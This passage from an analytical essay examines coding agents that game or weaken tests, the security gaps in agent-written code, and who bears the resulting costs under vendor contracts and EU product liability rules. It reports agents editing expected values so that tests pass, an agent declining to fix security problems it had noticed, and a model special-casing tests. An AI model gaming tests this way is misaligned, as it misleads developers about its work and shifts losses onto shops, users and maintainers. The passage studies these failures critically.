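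*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap on the 186 Python tasks in SusVibes. The coding agent OpenCode, running on GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93.0 percent of the tasks and the security tests on 28.5 percent.

Every task concerned a place where an earlier version of the code had a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of all agent code is insecure. They also didn't give the tasks to human programmers, who might have done no better with the same instructions. On the other hand, code that passes these security tests may have a different vulnerability. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) has a separate category, "correct but suspicious", for patches that avoid the known vulnerability but in which static analysis finds a new risk.

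One of the failures in Wu and colleagues' study came from a careful agent, Kimi K3, which had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But none of its checks used a hostile file, and it failed all four security tests because an uploaded file could make the server create any kind of object, including one that writes files to the server's disk.

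The researchers examined 20 of Kimi's failed attempts and found that it sometimes noticed a security problem in its own tests but decided not to fix it, reasoning that the test was too strict. In a real project, the same reasoning could lead an agent to weaken a test.

### When the test is the only record of a rule

Agents avoided some kinds of security hole much more often than others. Across all six models, 34 percent of attempts at memory safety tasks passed both sets of tests, compared with 18 percent for access control and less than 1 percent for exposure of private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers routinely check the length of a list, whereas the code doesn't specify which data a customer may see.

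The one-hour limit on the shop's reset link is a rule of the second kind. Once the agent has deleted the check, `test_expired_link` may be the only record of the limit in the project. When the agent changes "expired" to "ok" in that test, it removes the rule as well as the protection, and a later agent has no way to know that links should expire.

In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how much it matters whether a rule is written down. They had 15 models write network programs, including a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. One known defence against forged replies is to send each name in a random mix of capital and small letters and reject any reply that doesn't repeat the mix, which an attacker would have to guess.

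Of the fourteen models that produced a resolver, thirteen mentioned this defence when the researchers asked which security checks a resolver needs, yet none of the 42 programs included it. The agents' security specification left it out, and the tests they could run contained no attacks. When the researchers added it to the specification, the success rate of the corresponding attack fell from 100 to 34 percent.

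A general reminder also helps, as the last column of the table shows. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, three of the four models they retested improved by 15 to 21 percentage points. The reminder made little difference to holes that expose private data, probably because it doesn't specify which data is private.

### Security tests that pass for the wrong reason

A security test can also give false assurance when nobody has weakened it. *SecProbe* (2026), another evaluation of coding agents, includes a service that should accept a change to its settings only if the request has the current version number and a code that nobody has used before. A request with a used code and an old version number gets an error, but the error comes from the version check. A test that expects an error for this request would therefore pass even if the program never checked for used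 codes.

The shop could make the same mistake. If `test_expired_link` submitted a password that was too short and checked only that the reset failed, it would pass with or without the expiry check. *SecProbe* avoids this by keeping the rest of the request valid and changing only the condition under test.

Other tests include no attacks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an agent's patch for a program that sent user input to the operating system's command line. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the tests because they used only harmless input.

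Wu and colleagues found that many existing tests for the vulnerabilities they studied searched the program's text for a keyword or an error message instead of running the code, so an agent could pass some of them by adding a comment. They rewrote the tests, then pasted the official fixes into the vulnerable programs as comments and made sure that the new tests still failed.

If a model writes the security tests, it may help to have it write them before any code exists. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that does this. One agent writes a functional test and a security test from the task description and a list of relevant weaknesses, and it never sees the other agent's code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests detected fewer faults when the model had already written faulty code, which supports this order. But if the description leaves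 out the one-hour limit, the test probably will too.

### What turns up in real projects

Liu and colleagues, who studied how long issues from AI-written commits stay in the code, also found 22,687 security issues in 5,142 commits from 1,643 repositories. They estimate that AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. The same commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, so project growth probably doesn't fully explain the increase in security issues. Again, there is no comparable figure for human-written commits.

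One of these issues was in Microsoft's data-formulator, where GitHub Copilot added a feature that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query. The query works with a name like `orders`, so a functional test would pass. But an attacker who can choose the name could put database commands in it, and might be able to read or change other people's data. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before a maintainer removed it.

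Many of the flagged patterns can't be exploited as they stand. The most common, with 8,677 cases, was code that joins parts of a file path, which is dangerous only if an outsider controls one of the parts. In one project, hysteria2, Copilot ran a command through the operating system's shell, which is risky when the command contains user input. This command was fixed text, so an attacker couldn't change it. Liu and colleagues give examples of both kinds of issue but don't estimate how many are real vulnerabilities.

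Public security advisories give firmer evidence because they describe reported vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. It rates 43 of them high or critical. In an application called MyTube, code linked to Claude Code let people without an account gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password. The Radar uses language models to verify the links and warns that its results may contain errors.

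The tracker doesn't show how many of these holes attackers exploited. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a news article about the project, the researcher Hanqing Zhao says such vulnerabilities lead to breaches but doesn't name a specific breach.

None of these studies or trackers traces a confirmed vulnerability to a gamed or weakened test. The argument for a link rests on how gaming works, on the experiment by Liang and colleagues, and on the gap between functional and security tests. Some vulnerabilities may have come from gamed tests without anyone noticing the connection. Vibe Security Radar already traces each fix back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability and checks that commit for signs of an AI tool. Researchers could check whether the commits that introduced the 78 vulnerabilities it has found also changed a test.

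## Who pays for the damage?

A developer who merges code that games its tests benefits at once, because the task is finished and the build passes. Most of the damage comes later and often affects someone else.

Who bears the loss depends on what the test checked. Suppose the shop discovers the missing $15 surcharge after 50 weeks, when it has shipped 500 heavy parcels too cheaply. The developer saved perhaps an hour by letting the agent change `test_heavy` to expect $54. The shop has lost $7,500, another programmer has to trace the fault, and the customers who ordered heavy goods have paid $15 too little per parcel. The password-reset link that never expires causes no loss until an attack, when a customer loses an account.

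Nobody seems to have measured how the cost of gamed tests is divided. The closest studies cover AI-written code in general, and the contracts and laws apply to faulty code whether or not an agent gamed a test.

### The person who approves the change

Reviewers lose time, and careful ones lose the most. To catch the edit from 69 to 54, a reviewer has to find the price list and ask who changed it. She may get little credit for this. The company that He and colleagues followed aimed to double merged pull requests per engineer, and an hour spent checking an expected value would not have raised that count.

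If the reviewer misses the edit, the project's history still names her as the approver, and her colleagues may trust her less. But the person named may never have looked at the edit. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a financial-technology startup where agents worked through the developers' accounts. The researchers searched the agents' transcripts for commands that approved or merged a pull request. They checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand and confirmed 29 of the 30.

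These transcripts show that an agent issued the command, but not who decided it should. If the shop's history lists Dana as approving the new `test_heavy`, she may have read the diff, told her agent to approve it unread, or known nothing about it. This is only one startup, but any team that lets agents use people's accounts could have the same problem.

### Who looks after the code later

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) covers 508 files that agents created and 508 that people created in the same 100 repositories, along with every later commit to those files up to the end of January 2026. People made 83.2 percent of the 1,543 commits to the agents' files and 93.0 percent of the commits to the files people had created.

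This seems to contradict the finding in *Who Finishes the Job?* that agents open most of the fixes to their own merges. The two studies counted different things, and a third falls between them:

| Study | What it counted | Period after the code was added | Share by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | All commits to agent-created files | At least six months | 83.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits that changed agent-written lines | At least five months | 87.7% |
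| Rahman and colleagues | Follow-up pull requests that changed Devin's lines | 30 days | 74.5% |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Verified fixes to agents' merges | 30 days | 27.4% |

In Sawada and colleagues' sample, bug fixes made up only 11.7 percent of the commits to agents' files (181 commits), and new features were the most common type. Agents made 259 commits in total, so they could have written most of the fixes while people made nearly all the other commits.

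But data from Rahman and colleagues suggest that agents wrote only about an eighth of the fixes, in line with their share of all the commits that changed agent-written lines. When language models classified those commits, the agents' commits were no more likely than people's to be bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues think the remaining disagreement probably arises because *Who Finishes the Job?* counted only fixes to one specific earlier change, a measure they couldn't reproduce with their own data. *Who Finishes the Job?* is also probably missing human pull requests, which would inflate the agents' share.

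Timing explains some of the difference too. Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of them, and 14 continued the original task or were the next in a series of similar changes. Copilot's changes to its own code came a median of 42 days after the merge and were mostly maintenance. This suggests that agents, especially Devin, often finish work they started in the first few days, and that people do most of the work after that.

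The human share is probably somewhat too high in both long-term studies. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by their bot accounts, so a commit that an agent made through a developer's account counted as human. They left out Codex for this reason. Khosravani and Mockus found that Claude Code also works mostly through developers' accounts. When Rahman and colleagues also used co-author lines to identify agents, the human share in their data fell from 87.7 to 83.7 percent. Some agents leave no such line, so even the lower figure may be too high.

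Agents' files are not necessarily a heavy burden. They received about half as many commits as human files in the first month, and the changes were smaller. Sawada and colleagues warn that this may be because developers avoid code they find hard to understand, or because nobody uses some of the files. The main difficulty for maintainers of agent code is having to understand something that perhaps nobody on the team wrote. Meiklejohn, who gained speed by running the agents on his own app, also bore the consequences of their night of failing builds. In a larger team, the programmer who restores the surcharge and sees `test_heavy` fail may never have heard of the change that caused it.

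### Does a late discovery cost 100 times as much?

There is strong evidence against the general rule that a bug found in production costs 100 times as much to fix as one found early. Programmers often repeat the figure, usually without a study to support it. If it were true, gamed tests would be extremely expensive, because they delay the discovery of bugs.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues resolved in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than issues resolved soon after they arose. They don't claim that delay never matters, only that it doesn't add effort in every software project.

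Their projects predate coding agents, and a masked bug could be an exception because the passing test misleads the programmer. That would make diagnosis slower, but probably not 100 times slower.

The effort of fixing a bug is also only part of its cost. Menzies and colleagues measured the work of resolving an issue, not the harm that the fault did in the meantime. Suppose it takes $300 of a programmer's time to find and restore the surcharge, however long the fault has been there, and the shop ships ten heavy parcels a week:

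| Fault found after | Diagnosis and repair | Lost surcharges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $300 | $150 | $450 |
| 10 weeks | $300 | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| 50 weeks | $300 | $7,500 | $7,800 |

The repair costs the same in every row, but the total after 50 weeks is 17 times the total after one. Even if the passing test tripled the repair cost to $900, lost surcharges would still make up most of the 50-week total. The shop can't easily recover them, because customers who paid the advertised price a year ago will not welcome another bill.

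This changes who should care about late discovery. A programming team that tracks only its own hours may see no reason to hurry, because the repair will take no longer if it waits. The losses appear in the shop's accounts, which the team may never look at. By contrast, a fault that does no harm until an attack or a disk failure causes no loss for months and then a large one on a single day.

### Outages at large companies

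*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by Undo, a company that makes debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. As the article describes the question, Undo asked them whether, in the previous six months, their organisation had suffered an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools, and 81% said yes.

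The survey result is weaker than the claim that AI code has caused outages at four in five organisations. A production incident can be much smaller than an outage, and "linked to" is vaguer than "caused". The survey also doesn't separate test gaming from other problems, so a respondent could answer yes because an agent misread a requirement, wrote a slow query or gave bad advice during a repair.

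Large companies have many incidents, so a high percentage of companies can have at least one linked to AI code even if most of their incidents aren't. If each company had 20 incidents in six months, and each incident had an 8 percent chance of being linked to AI code, about 81 percent of the companies would have at least one such incident. The article gives no comparable figure for incidents linked to code that people wrote. Undo also has a commercial interest in convincing companies that debugging is a problem.

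Seventy-nine percent of the leaders surveyed said that their release cycles were no faster than before AI. They said their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and that 35 percent of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it. If that's accurate, a developer can finish tasks sooner without the company releasing any sooner, because the time saved writing code is spent debugging it. But the survey was a vendor's, and the managers who answered it may not know exactly how their engineers spend their time.

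### Can the firm pass the bill to the vendor?

Under the standard contracts, a firm that loses money because its agent faked a repair is unlikely to recover any of it from the company that sold the agent.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and recorded who owns the output, who is responsible for it, and how far each provider limits its liability. The providers consistently gave users rights in the generated code and left them responsible for its correctness. GitHub, for example, makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over the output, but not if they have disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

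Two vendors' terms show what this means in practice. Cursor's *Terms of Service* make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion and for "bearing all risks associated with" its use. Cursor added this warning in June 2025, according to Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, found the same clause in the version dated September 3, 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual plans such as Claude Pro, are similar:

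| | Cursor | Anthropic, individual plans |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the output | The user evaluates it | The user must confirm its accuracy independently |
| What the agent does by itself | The user bears all risks of code that runs automatically | The user is responsible for all actions |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded |
| Most the vendor will pay | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
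| Business customers | A separate agreement, if the firm has one | Separate commercial terms, including for API use |

All of these limits apply only as far as the law allows. If the shop pays $20 a month for its agent, the most it could recover under either set of terms is $120. The vendor would also argue that the $7,500 in missing surcharges is a lost profit, which the vendor doesn't owe. Anthropic goes further and requires users to cover its losses from claims over products they build with its services. A large company may be able to negotiate better terms.

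There is a reasonable case for these terms. The vendor doesn't know the shop's prices, and the shop decides which tests to keep and what to merge. A company that charges $20 a month also can't insure every program its customers write. But the vendor trains the model, and customers can't inspect or change that training. Anthropic traced special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to how the model was trained. If customers bear all the losses, a vendor has less financial reason to prevent gaming, although it still risks its reputation and future sales.

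Treude argues that such contracts made sense when a person supervised every suggestion, but fit less well now that agents plan and carry out changes with little supervision. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, which sells a feature that can approve pull requests against criteria the customer set up once. Cursor's terms still leave the evaluation to the customer. According to the paper, the two are consistent on an ordinary reading of the contract, because customers stay responsible for work they delegate, even to Cursor's own product. A team can therefore pay Cursor to review a change that Cursor's agent wrote, and still bear the loss if both the agent and the reviewer get it wrong.

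### Users and the new European rules

People who use the finished software never agreed to the contract between the firm and its AI vendor. In the European Union, they will soon have stronger rights against the firm under *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Member states have until that date to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

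The Directive makes manufacturers liable without fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union now explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats its developer as the manufacturer. The developer therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that the build passed its tests, or that a competent engineer reviewed the code and missed the weakened test. The developer can't exclude this liability in its terms of service either.

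The rules protect only natural persons, and only against certain kinds of harm:

- death and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

Financial loss alone isn't enough for a claim under the Directive. The shop can't use it to recover its surcharges, and a customer whom a faulty function overcharged by $15 can't use it to get the money back. It also may not help the customer whose account an attacker took over, unless the attacker destroyed some personal data. Other laws may apply in these cases.

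The Directive would matter more for an app that backs up family photos. Suppose an agent loosens a test that checks whether restored photos match the originals, and an update then corrupts thousands of customers' pictures. The company that sells the app would be liable for the lost data, even if it didn't know the agent had changed the test. Money would not fully make up for the lost photos.

It's less clear whether an injured user could also claim against the company that made the coding agent. The European Union treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers too, but it doesn't regard mere source code as a product. The defective product in this example is the backup app. A court will probably have to decide the question. If the app's maker pays its customers and then asks the agent's vendor to share the cost, a liability cap like Cursor's could still limit how much it recovers.

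The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a file-copying library isn't liable under it if the library loses someone's photos. But a company that builds the library into a commercial product is responsible for the whole product, including defects that came from the library. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying free software can still count as commercial activity if users provide personal data in exchange.

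### Projects that depend on the code

The open-source exemption protects volunteers, but it leaves the projects that use their code to bear the losses from its faults. If a library's maintainer saves an hour by merging a gamed change, and 200 projects each spend three hours tracing the resulting fault, other people lose 600 hours to a decision they had no part in. Some may respond by testing the library themselves or replacing it, which takes more time. Researchers were in this position when they had to check Sakana AI's "correct" kernels for gaming before using them.

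A project passes on its tests along with its code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents claimed would make programs faster. Of 30 that projects had merged, nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Of the merged changes, 28 came with tests, and in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code.

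Those 17 may still be good tests. A change that only makes a program faster shouldn't change its answers, so a test of those answers should pass both before and after. But such a test can't show that the change made anything faster, and it won't fail if a later change slows the program down again. A maintainer who sees a performance fix with passing tests could easily assume that the tests would catch a slowdown.

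Later agents make the same kind of assumption, often with less to check it against. If the shop asks an agent to add express delivery, the agent will read `shipping_cost` and its tests to learn how pricing works, and both will show a price of $54 for a 25 kg parcel. If express delivery costs $10 more, the agent will probably write a test that expects $64, and the shop will undercharge for express parcels too. The developer who pays for the agent's time gets a feature built on the wrong price, and whoever eventually restores the surcharge will have to explain two failing tests instead of one.
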